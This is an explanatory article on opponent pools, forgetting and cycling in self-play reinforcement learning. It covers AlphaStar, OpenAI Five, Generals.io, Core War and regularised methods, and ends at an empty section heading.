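*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, then improved through reinforcement learning. Its final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the official server.

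### The AlphaStar league

Twelve agents trained by reinforcement learning against opponents from a *league*, a collection of frozen players that grew to almost 900 over 44 days.

| Learning agents | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one for each race | Latest main agents and all past players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
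| 3 main exploiters | Main agents, current or past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents have to do well against every player in the league, and they are the ones that later played people. A main exploiter only has to find a weakness in the main agents, even if its own strategy is easy to beat. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat.

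DeepMind found that fictitious self-play alone didn't produce strong agents. It explained that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent concentrates on the easier ones. The neglected strategies then seem less and less effective, and the agent abandons them even if they could have worked. Exploiters bring such strategies back into training.

Each main agent played 35 per cent of its games in self-play, against the latest main agents. Another 50 per cent were against players from the whole history of the league, mostly those it found hardest to beat. The remaining 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that it could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, these games also went to self-play.

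### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Uniform sampling from past players wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. AlphaStar's alternative, *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP), chooses opponent B with probability

*P*(B) = *f*(*w*(B)) / Σ *f*(*w*(C))

Here *w*(B) is the agent's win rate against B, and the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The standard weighting, *f*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)^*p*, favours the hardest opponents, and a larger *p* favours them more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use *f*(*w*) = *w*(1 − *w*), which favours opponents of similar strength.

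Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against one opponent, 50 per cent against another and 20 per cent against a third. The table shows how often it would play each.

| Agent's win rate | Uniform | 1 − *w* | (1 − *w*)² | *w*(1 − *w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.3% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 27.8% | 50% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 57.1% | 71.1% | 32% |

If the agent partly forgets how to beat the first opponent, and the agent's win rate against it falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the squared weighting raises that opponent's share of games from 1.1 to 28.8 per cent. This gives the agent more practice at what it has forgotten.

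This only works if the win rates are up to date. An opponent the agent always beats has a weight of zero and gets no training games, so training alone would never reveal that the agent had started losing to it. AlphaStar avoided this by running separate evaluation games throughout training.

PFSP also makes it harder to ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose a league has 99 players that the agent beats 90 per cent of the time and one exploiter that it beats only 10 per cent of the time. The exploiter would get 1 per cent of the games under uniform sampling and 45 per cent under the squared weighting.

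### A strong agent that forgets

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified experiment. They used one map and one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and trained only main agents, for 10 billion steps. They measured strength by Elo against a fixed test set of 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies and 40 early players from the full league. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

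| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half latest self, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| Latest self only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | About 70% |
| All past versions, uniformly | 1143 | About 70% |

The agent trained against its latest self was almost as strong as the agent trained with the mixed scheme. The mixed agent led by 21 Elo points, which predicts a score of only 53 per cent in games between the two. But when each agent played its own most difficult past version, the mixed agent typically won 71 per cent of its games, while the latest-self agent typically lost slightly more often than it won.

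This is the clearest published case of high strength hiding forgetting, because the same experiment measured both and used opponents from outside the run to measure strength. Judging by the Elo ratings alone, the past versions appeared to make hardly any difference. Hernandez and colleagues found similar patterns of forgetting, but in much smaller games and only among each agent's own checkpoints.

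Remembering how to beat past versions isn't enough either. Agents trained with the two schemes without self-play beat their past versions about as reliably as the mixed agent did, but they were 267 and 397 Elo weaker. Each agent was compared only with its own past versions, so a weak agent could get a high minimum win rate by beating even weaker predecessors.

The 46 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of forgetting. It is a minimum win rate, which is biased towards unlucky results, but this bias affects all four schemes and so is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. An agent that has stopped improving would also score about 50 per cent against its most recent copy, even if it had forgotten nothing. The latest-self agent's high Elo makes this less likely to be the main explanation, but a full win-rate matrix would be better evidence than the minimum alone.

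It is also unclear how far the result generalises. The experiment covered about a seventeenth of a main agent's full training, and a longer run gives an agent more time to forget. The published chart shows one figure for each scheme, so we can't tell how much repeated runs would vary.

However, human data may have limited forgetting in all four schemes. The agents started by imitating people, and training penalised them for moving too far from that starting policy. In the same simplified setup, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149. An agent trained from scratch against its latest self might therefore forget more than this experiment suggests. The experiment is good evidence that a strong agent can still forget how to beat earlier opponents, but how much it forgets probably depends on the game and the training method.

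A later result from a card game also suggests that past opponents can add little strength. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared latest-self training with training against earlier checkpoints. Latest-self training did slightly better with both learning algorithms tested. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent has already learned to punish, so games against them teach it less. It also suggests that the variety might help in a longer run. The comparison measured strength rather than forgetting, so the latest-self agents may still have forgotten more.

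In AlphaStar, exploiters added much more strength than past versions did. Adding main exploiters to the simplified league raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

### Did the full league go in circles?

Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium among all players in the league at each point in training. It gave most of its weight to recent players, whereas old players would have regained weight if the league had been cycling. Player 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and had dropped out five days later, once newer players dominated it.

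They also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, while about 200 contained only main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents in the league, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, calculate from the published settings that each main agent contributed 86 players, or 258 in total. These players form about 2.8 million groups of three, of which roughly one in 14,000 was a cycle. Among the roughly 118 million groups with at least one exploiter, about one in 40 was. The league therefore contained many cycles between trained agents, even though its main agents mostly improved without cycling.

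The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. But the main agents kept learning, while each exploiter started again from the same network trained to imitate humans and had limited time. The exploiters could therefore have missed weaknesses that took longer to find.

Han and colleagues built a similar league with far less computing power, training only Zerg agents on 288 graphics processors. Their exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent, and the gap grew during training. The exploiters' failure was a sign of too little training time rather than a robust main agent.

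The best evidence that AlphaStar hadn't overfitted to its league comes from 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, such as attacking early or building flying units early. The main agents never trained against them, yet did better against them as training progressed. However, these 17 agents were trained to carry out strategies people had chosen in advance, not to find AlphaStar's weaknesses, so they could miss a counter-strategy nobody had thought to include.

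Han and colleagues also found that PFSP let their agent consistently surpass its earlier versions but wasn't enough to discover robust or novel strategies. When they copied AlphaStar's types of agent, the league still showed little variety after five days. They then started some exploiters from six networks that each imitated a different human strategy, and let others continue from earlier exploiters instead of starting over. They report that this produced a much more varied league.

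AlphaStar's games against people couldn't show whether it had a weakness that opponents could exploit repeatedly, because it played under anonymous accounts and they had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well it would perform against someone who played it many times.

### OpenAI Five and strategy collapse

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It learned from self-play for ten months, without human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the term *strategy collapse* for the forgetting that can happen when an agent only has to beat its latest version. To prevent this, OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones.

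A copy of the agent joined the pool of older versions every ten training iterations. Each version *i* had a quality score *q*ᵢ, and the program chose it with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to e^(*q*ᵢ). A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat version *i*, the program lowered that version's score:

new *q*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − η/(*Np*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of versions in the pool and η is 0.01. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same.

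Dividing by *p*ᵢ compensates for some versions playing more often than others. A version that plays half as often loses twice as much score per defeat. Each version's score therefore falls by an average of η*w*/*N* per game against the pool, where *w* is the current agent's win rate against that version.

Suppose the pool has 100 versions that start with equal scores, and the agent plays 20,000 games against them. The score of a version that always loses drops by about 2, while the score of one that loses half the time drops by about 1. The agent then plays the second version about 2.7 (e) times as often as the first.

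This rule reacts to forgetting more gradually than PFSP does. Suppose the agent forgets how to beat a version whose score has fallen by 2. That score can't rise again, so it stays where it is while the scores of versions that still lose keep dropping. A version that was 2 points higher at that point and always loses would take another 20,000 games against the pool to drop to the same score. Under PFSP, the forgotten version's share of games would rise as soon as the estimated win rate changed.

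The scores are also a rough record of training. Early on, most older versions had very low scores because the agent was improving quickly. Later, many more past versions remained in regular use, which OpenAI attributes to slower progress. But an old version can also stay difficult because the agent has forgotten how to beat it, and the scores don't show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have tested whether the 20 per cent share of past opponents was necessary. The paper compares different batch sizes, time horizons, numbers of heroes and several other settings, but neither its main experiments nor its appendix on self-play includes a run with a different share. According to the paper, the team chose many details "without full ablations" because experiments at this scale were so expensive. OpenAI Five's success therefore doesn't show how much the older opponents contributed,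 or whether strategy collapse would have happened without them.

OpenAI's published ratings could also have missed forgetting. During training, separate computers rated the agent with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo, by playing it against 83 fixed reference agents. To reduce the number of games needed, OpenAI mostly matched the agent with references of similar strength and avoided those it was expected to beat more than 85 per cent of the time. If the agent had started losing to a much weaker old version, the rating would probably not have shown it.

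According to OpenAI (2019), the final agent, which beat the world champions in April 2019, won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version from August 2018. The games used the newer release of Dota 2, which favoured the newer agent, but a margin this large still indicates great progress. The comparison did not include the versions in between.

The paper does record one clear regression, though its suspected cause was different. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of the game and software. When Rerun's agents began using an item called Divine Rapier, their rating against the reference opponents fell. With the item banned, they kept improving.

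Heroes drop this item when they die, and an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI suspects that this made the rewards so variable that the network couldn't learn to predict them. The rating loss isn't evidence of strategy collapse. Rerun eventually won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### Repeatable wins in the Arena

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days in an event called Arena. OpenAI knew that clever strategies had worked against its earlier one-against-one bot, and wanted to find out whether people could reliably beat the new program. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games (99.4 per cent) against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0 per cent.

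The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so every team faced the same version. Teams that found an effective strategy could therefore repeat it without the program adapting.

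One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, days after the reigning world champions had lost both of their games to it. ONE Esports reports that the team consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking along several paths at once instead of gathering for one large fight. A team with an even chance in every game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so these wins were almost certainly not luck.

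OpenAI's paper describes the agent as relying heavily on large group battles. Split-pushing may have worked by avoiding them, but none of these accounts includes a test of that explanation. They also don't show whether an earlier version of OpenAI Five could have stopped the strategy, so the streak is evidence of a repeatable weakness but not of forgetting.

Few other teams won more than once. OpenAI counts 42 losses to 29 teams. One team had ten of those wins, so the other 28 shared 32, of which at most four could be repeat wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three in a row, but that would take six repeat wins, which doesn't fit OpenAI's totals.

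Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses. He said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The small number of repeat wins supports this, because more teams would probably have won by split-pushing if it had been easy to copy, unless they learned about it too late.

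### Recorded regressions and presumed cycles

Several later projects cite cycles or forgetting as a reason for their design, but that doesn't mean they recorded either. For example, Gavin and Bronz adopted PFSP for their interception drones because agents trained through self-play are known to forget past opponents. The catch rates described earlier compare agents after training, so they can't show whether any agent lost a skill it had learned.

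Lees and Matiisen trained a program to play Tablut, a game in which one side attacks and the other defends. Until iteration 75, it won about 70 to 80 per cent of its games against past checkpoints, whichever side it played. By iteration 100, its win rate had risen to 86 per cent as attacker but fallen to 52 per cent as defender. They suggest that the rules may favour the attacker or that defence may be harder to learn.

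Forgetting could also explain part of this decline. Alternatively, the defender may have got no worse but faced stronger attackers as new checkpoints joined the pool. Testing later defenders against the same attackers from before iteration 75 would separate these explanations. If their win rate still fell, they must have lost some of their ability to beat those attackers.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) reports a much cleaner result for a system that trained simulated robots to play competitive games such as sumo and boxing. It tested the final agent against checkpoints from throughout training, using three training runs and 1,000 matches per pairing. In every game, the final agent won or drew more than half of its matches against every checkpoint. In boxing, it won over 80 per cent of its matches against every earlier checkpoint.

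The boxing result is strong evidence that the final agent hadn't forgotten how to beat its predecessors. The general result is weaker evidence because it counts draws the same as wins. An agent that won 20 per cent of its games, drew 35 per cent and lost 45 per cent would pass, even though it lost more often than it won. Testing only the final agent also misses any skills it lost and regained during training.

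Cycles are a presumed danger in the strategy game Generals.io, where two players, mostly hidden from each other, expand their territory on a grid and try to capture the opposing general. Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026) describes two successive programs. Plain self-play always led the first one to the same very aggressive style, which people could beat by defending well and building a lasting advantage. This weakness was not a cycle, because the program stayed with one style.

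Straka changed the first program by adding an extra reward for gaining land, armies and castles, and by drawing its opponents from a pool of three past checkpoints. When the current agent won more than 60 per cent of its games against the pool, it replaced the oldest checkpoint. Straka gives cycles and overfitting as reasons for the pool but reports no cycle from training. Straka thinks the extra reward probably accounted for most of the improvement.

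The second program dropped both changes and trained only against the latest version of itself. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that it reached superhuman strength after seven days on four graphics processors. It finished first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

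Both players knew they were facing a program, and it used the same frozen network throughout. One of them therefore had 256 games to find a reliable counter-strategy, but won only 26 per cent. This is a better test of repeatable weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous games, though two people can try only a small fraction of the possible strategies. The result also shows that a program can become superhuman at a complex game of hidden information without a pool of past opponents. Straka and colleagues didn't train a matching agent with a pool, so we don't know whether one would have helped.

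Their most relevant evidence on forgetting is indirect. They deployed a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. After each training iteration, they set the average to 99.9 per cent of its old value plus 0.1 per cent of the new weights, so it mainly reflected the last thousand iterations.

In three large runs, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint from iteration 4,000 onwards. Its lead averaged 65 Elo, or a score of about 59 per cent, but had shrunk to 32 Elo by iteration 39,000.

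Straka and colleagues suggest two reasons for this advantage. Averaging smooths out abrupt changes from individual updates, and it may preserve skills against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Only the second explanation involves forgetting, and matches between the averaged and latest networks can't distinguish between them. A better test would be to play both networks against versions from several hundred iterations earlier. If forgetting contributes, the latest network should do unusually badly against some of those versions, and the averaged network should do better against them.

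## Does keeping old opponents in training cure the problem?

Keeping old opponents in training usually reduces forgetting and cycling, but it doesn't reliably make an agent stronger or harder to exploit.

The first purpose of keeping old opponents in training is rehearsal. While an old opponent B*ⱼ* stays in the pool, its share of games *q*ₜ(*j*) stays above zero, so the average score that training tries to raise still includes the score against it. If the two-weight network that forgot how to punish a gambit plays the old opponent in 20 per cent of its games, its score against that opponent falls from 0.905 to about 0.24 after 14 updates and then starts to recover. After 16 updates it scores 0.25 against the old opponent and 0.77 against the new one, compared with −0.63 and 0.91 without rehearsal. With a share of 5 per cent, its score against the old opponent would drop well below zero before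 recovering.

The second job is to stand in for an average of past strategies. A pool with equal weights gives the agent the same kind of opponent as fictitious self-play, and that opponent changes slowly. In the rule that Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, use for continuous games such as racing, the new average after *k* rounds is

*k*/(*k* + 1) × old average + 1/(*k* + 1) × newest best response

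so the response added after 99 rounds makes up only 1 per cent of the average.

The average is rough because a network rarely trains long enough to reach a best response. Training against an average also doesn't turn the latest network, which developers usually deploy, into an average.

In the disc game, if an agent at *v* follows the gradient of its score against a pool, its squared distance from the centre changes at a rate equal to twice that score. An agent that beats its pool therefore moves away from the unbeatable policy at the centre and becomes more exploitable.

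### How many old versions, and how often

The designer of a pool chooses how many versions to keep, how to weight them and what share of games to give them. Together, these choices determine how often the agent faces each version. If 20 per cent of games go to a pool of ten equally weighted versions, the agent faces each one in one game in 50. With 1,000 versions, it faces each in one game in 5,000, which may be too little practice to preserve a skill. A smaller pool lets the agent face each opponent more often, but it drops old versions sooner, and the agent can then forget how to play against them.

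Weighting opponents unequally allows a large pool without spreading practice so thinly. AlphaStar favoured opponents that the agent found hard, and OpenAI Five gradually gave fewer games to versions that kept losing. MAESTRO, the method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also stores a separate set of difficult maps for each past opponent, because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest map on average don't necessarily make the hardest combination.

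### Simulated wrestlers

The right amount of opponent history to use in training can depend on the players' bodies, even when the game and the learning algorithm are the same. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used PPO to train simulated bodies in four contests. These were a race in which two agents must pass each other to reach opposite goals, a contest between a runner and a blocker, a penalty shoot-out, and sumo wrestling, in which an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The bodies were a two-legged humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight.

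When two ants in the race trained only against each other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Training against random older versions was more stable. This benefit is separate from rehearsal. The older versions probably gave the weaker ant opponents it could still beat, so it kept receiving useful rewards.

Bansal and colleagues then varied how far back the opponents came from. If the latest version is number *v*, they picked an opponent uniformly between versions δ*v* and *v*. Setting δ to 1 gives latest-self training, and setting it to 0 uses the whole history. They trained sumo agents with four values of δ, then matched agents with equal amounts of training against one another. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining matches were draws.

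| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Both humanoids and ants won least often when they trained only against the latest version of themselves. Humanoids did best when their opponents came from the most recent half of their training history, and extending the pool back to the beginning removed most of the benefit. Ants gained almost nothing until the pool covered the whole history.

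Bansal and colleagues suggest that this depends on what the earliest versions could do. An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it loses within a few steps and its opponent learns little, but an untrained ant stays on its feet and is still an obstacle in a small ring. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing only the untrained versions. They also describe only one agent for each setting, so the small differences among the first three ants could easily come from chance in training. The humanoid result is harder to attribute to chance, because the agent trained on the recent half beat the latest-only agent in 59 per cent of matches and lost 13 per cent.

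In the same project, agents overfit to the opponents they trained with. After very long training, they did well against some kinds of opponent but not against others, such as agents from a run with a different random seed. Training against old versions from the same run doesn't fully solve this, because those versions share the run's history. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies in parallel and had each policy play the others, including their earlier versions.

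They compared the best of these three with the best of three policies that had each trained alone. Over 800 games, the humanoid from the group did significantly better, while the ant did about as well as the one trained alone. The researchers suspect that separate ant runs produced such similar behaviour that the extra policies added little variety. This suggests that the number of policies matters less than how differently they play. In *Competitive self play*, their summary for OpenAI, Bansal, Mordatch and colleagues recommend combining parallel policies with earlier versions.

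### Fighting programs in Core War

A longer history also reduces cycles among programs that a language model writes. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied Core War, a game from 1984 in which short programs called warriors share one simulated computer memory. Each warrior tries to crash the others, for instance by overwriting their code with an instruction that stops any program that runs it. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so warriors can also rewrite themselves.

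Each round of the experiment searches for a new champion. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, edits an existing warrior, and the program tests the result in battle. To keep the search varied, the program sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, and saves the best warrior of each kind. Each round's champion becomes an opponent in later rounds. The history length *K* sets how many recent champions a new warrior has to fight. With *K* = 1 it fights only the last champion, and with *K* = 10 up to ten.

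Kumar and colleagues counted three-way cycles among the champions. Raising *K* from 1 to 10 cut the total across all runs by 77 per cent.

This is good evidence that the longer history worked as intended, but the test is limited. In any such cycle, the newest champion must lose to one of the two older ones. With *K* = 10, the newest champion had usually trained against both, so the count largely measures performance against training opponents. During the search, all the warriors fight in a single battle, whereas the count uses one-on-one matches. Some cycles may remain because a warrior can survive the group battle without being able to beat each opponent separately.

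Human-written warriors can serve as test opponents from outside the run. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran one search against each of 294 human warriors, with no later rounds. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the human ones, but each beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average. Most were therefore specialists that had probably overfitted to their one opponent.

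When Kumar and colleagues ran several rounds and tested the champions on 317 human warriors, breadth rose from round to round at every history length. Even at *K* = 1, where warriors faced only the last champion, they became better at handling opponents they had never met. This complicates the earlier results, which seem to show that training against one opponent makes a program narrow and training against a long history makes it broad.

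One reason may be that every round starts with all the previous champions as material to edit, even when only one of them serves as an opponent. Useful code can therefore survive after the opponent that made it useful has gone. A network trained only against its latest self has no such archive. Facing a new opponent each round may also favour general methods over tricks that work only once.

Later champions are also the result of more search. Running the same number of rounds against one unchanging opponent would show how much changing the opponent matters, and starting each round without the old champions would show the effect of the archive. Even without these controls, the experiment shows that cycling can occur without narrowness, since programs trained with *K* = 1 went through many more cycles while still becoming broader.

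### What a pool costs

An agent learns little from many of its games against old versions. Suppose it gains 1,000 Elo over 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. It is then more than 400 Elo stronger than about 60 of them, and should score over 90 per cent against each. If it plays every checkpoint equally often, the outcome of most games is nearly certain. This probably contributed to the low Elo of the AlphaStar agent that trained uniformly on its past versions.

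Games against the pool also supply less training data. When the latest network plays itself, the Generals.io program of Straka and colleagues trains on both players' moves. In a game against a frozen opponent, only the learner's moves contribute. If games are equally long, playing 20 per cent of them against the pool reduces the training data by 10 per cent, and playing all of them against it halves the data.

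Storage is less of a problem when the network is small. The Generals.io network has 15.35 million weights, so at four bytes each, one copy takes up about 61 megabytes and a thousand copies about 61 gigabytes. The storage needed grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the computer also has to load and run many different opponents.

Methods that train a new best response for every addition to the pool, such as PSRO, need much more computation because each addition is a complete reinforcement learning problem. Karthikeyan and Pant warn that a limited budget forces researchers to cut this training short, which fills the pool with undertrained policies. They also note that larger populations bring diminishing returns.

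### Stabilising the learner instead

Another approach changes the learner's update, rather than its opponent, to stop the cycling. It adds *regularisation*, here a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is often the uniform policy, which gives every move the same probability.

In *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), each new policy maximises its expected score minus two penalties. One is α times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and the other is 1/ε times its KL divergence from the previous policy. Here α is the strength of the pull and ε is the step size. With a uniform reference, the multiplicative-weights update from the rock-paper-scissors example becomes

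new *x*ᵢ ∝ (*x*ᵢ e^(ε*u*ᵢ))^(1/(1 + αε))

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The exponent is below 1, which evens out the probabilities a little at every step.

With ε = 1 and no pull, the agent that started at 50 per cent rock spiralled outwards, and its exploitability rose from 0.25 to 0.80 in 14 updates. With α = 0.2, the agent spirals inwards from the same start. After 14 updates it plays 38 per cent rock, 36 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, and its exploitability has fallen to 0.13.

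The pull has to be strong enough for the step size. Near the equilibrium of this game, each update multiplies the agent's distance from it by

√(1 + ε²/3) / (1 + αε)

With ε = 1, this is below 1 only if α is more than about 0.155. Smaller steps allow a weaker pull, and with ε = 0.1 an α of 0.017 is enough.

Rock-paper-scissors makes this method look better than it is, because the game's equilibrium happens to be the uniform policy. In the contest to name the higher number, a pull towards uniform play would make the agent keep naming low numbers some of the time. Researchers deal with this bias by weakening the pull during training or by changing the policy that the agent is pulled towards.

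DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, used *regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD), which learns for a while with a fixed reference policy, makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats. Each side in Stratego has 40 pieces, and neither player can see what an opposing piece is until it fights. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, as saying he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced player.

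Its successor in Stratego, Ataraxos, became superhuman with a few thousand dollars of training. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, started with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduced both together. Strong regularisation damps the cycling while the agent learns quickly, and weaker regularisation later lets it get closer to the best policy.

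Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, so the match was partly a test for weaknesses he could exploit repeatedly. The program searched ahead before each move, so the result doesn't show how strong the trained network would be without search.

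### Do simple methods match populations?

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, directly compared ordinary reinforcement learning with methods specialised for games with hidden information. They suspected that ordinary reinforcement learning had a bad reputation in these games because researchers had used the wrong settings, in particular too little regularisation. They hypothesised that, when well tuned, it would match or beat the specialised methods.

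They tested seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose algorithms, namely PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD. The other four were PSRO, R-NaD, NFSP (a neural version of fictitious self-play), and ESCHER, which builds on the regret-minimising methods used in poker. The five games were a small version of liar's dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex (in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board), all four with the opponent's moves hidden. These games have millions of distinct situations but are small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly.

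For every combination of game and algorithm, the group tried 50 settings with three seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that settings that had only been lucky would lose their advantage. This took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the general-purpose ones. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games, while PSRO did well only occasionally, in one of the Hex games.

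This is strong evidence that a population isn't necessary in games of this kind. But R-NaD, a regularised method, usually did worse than PPO, so the results don't simply favour regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues also note that four of their games are similar, that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and that longer runs might change the ranking.

The comparison also had no equivalent of OpenAI Five's opponent pool, since none of the seven methods was a tuned PPO agent that played some of its games against old checkpoints. The study shows that self-play with enough regularisation can do without the added mechanisms of NFSP and PSRO, but not whether playing a small share of games against old opponents would improve it further.

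*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later extended the comparison to larger games. Its method resembles R-NaD but uses PPO for the updates. The study also ran NFSP and PSRO with PPO and matched training budgets where possible. Both population methods often improved more slowly than NashPG, and both lost to it on average in full-size liar's dice, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. NashPG's lead over MMD was clear only in poker.

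Yu and colleagues also replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO. This made it worse in the two smallest games but much better in larger ones, where it nearly matched NashPG. R-NaD's poor results in large games therefore seem to come mostly from how it updates the network, not from moving the reference.

Regularisation needs tuning too. In two small poker games, NashPG, R-NaD and MMD all did badly when the regularisation was too weak or too strong. The theory is also incomplete. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a method in the same family as PPO approaches a regularised equilibrium in self-play, but the proof applies to the best policy reached during training, which isn't necessarily the last. Yu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges, but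 say the proof doesn't carry over to the practical version.

A uniform reference, which pulls the agent towards random play, works poorly when most moves are bad, because the agent has to keep practising them. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where agents walk across a small grid to choose rock, paper or scissors, and forfeit if they end up anywhere else. A strong pull towards random steps made agents forfeit. A pull weak enough to prevent this was too weak to stop them from settling on just one of the three.

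Their alternative pulls the network towards a moving average of its own past weights. As the agent stops forfeiting, the average does too. But if the agent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the average retains some of each. In the grid version of the game, this method reached low exploitability within 2 million steps. One of the uniform methods learned almost nothing for 7 million steps, and the other stayed highly exploitable throughout. Their method had the lowest exploitability in most of the nine games tested.

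Like a pool of old opponents, the moving average preserves past policies. It blends them together and uses the result to guide the agent's own play, rather than keeping them as opponents. This needs only one extra copy of the network, but it gives the agent no direct practice against any particular old version.

The superhuman Generals.io program, which trained without a pool, also used regularisation, in the form of a bonus for unpredictable play that pulled it towards the uniform policy. It won 22 of 23 games against its predecessor, which had trained with a pool, and lost the other because of a connection failure. But the two programs differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that the pool did harm.

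### Opponents that no past version ever was

A pool of past versions contains only strategies that training has already produced. Plain self-play kept leading the first Generals.io program to the same aggressive style, so saving more checkpoints would mostly have added more aggressive opponents, not the patient defenders that beat it.

Parallel runs help only if they produce different strategies, which the ants' runs apparently did not. Even a program that beats most opponents can have weaknesses. One of the best warriors from *Digital Red Queen* lost to 49 of the 317 human-written warriors, although its training had favoured winning against a growing list of past champions. It beat 254 and tied with 14.

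Regularisation has a more ambitious aim: a policy with zero exploitability, which can't lose on average to any opponent, including ones that have never existed. Rudolph and colleagues could check how close their agents came to zero because their games were small. In the larger games, Yu and colleagues had to train an opponent against each finished agent, which gives only a lower bound on its exploitability.

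Unpredictable play also does not guarantee that an agent will discover the strategies it is missing in a large game. If a plan needs 20 unusual moves in a row and the agent plays each with a probability of 1 per cent, the whole sequence will occur about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Unless completing part of the plan improves the agent's results, training has nothing to reinforce, so the agent and its past versions will almost certainly never play the plan, and the agent will get no practice in answering it.

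## How do these failures leave counter-strategies unlearned?

In this section, an *attack* is an opponent's strategy, and a *defence* is a counter-strategy that beats it. An agent can lack a defence because it forgot one it had learned, its training is cycling, it overfitted to its training opponents, or it never faced the attack in training. The last cause is a separate problem from the other three.

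### Telling the causes apart

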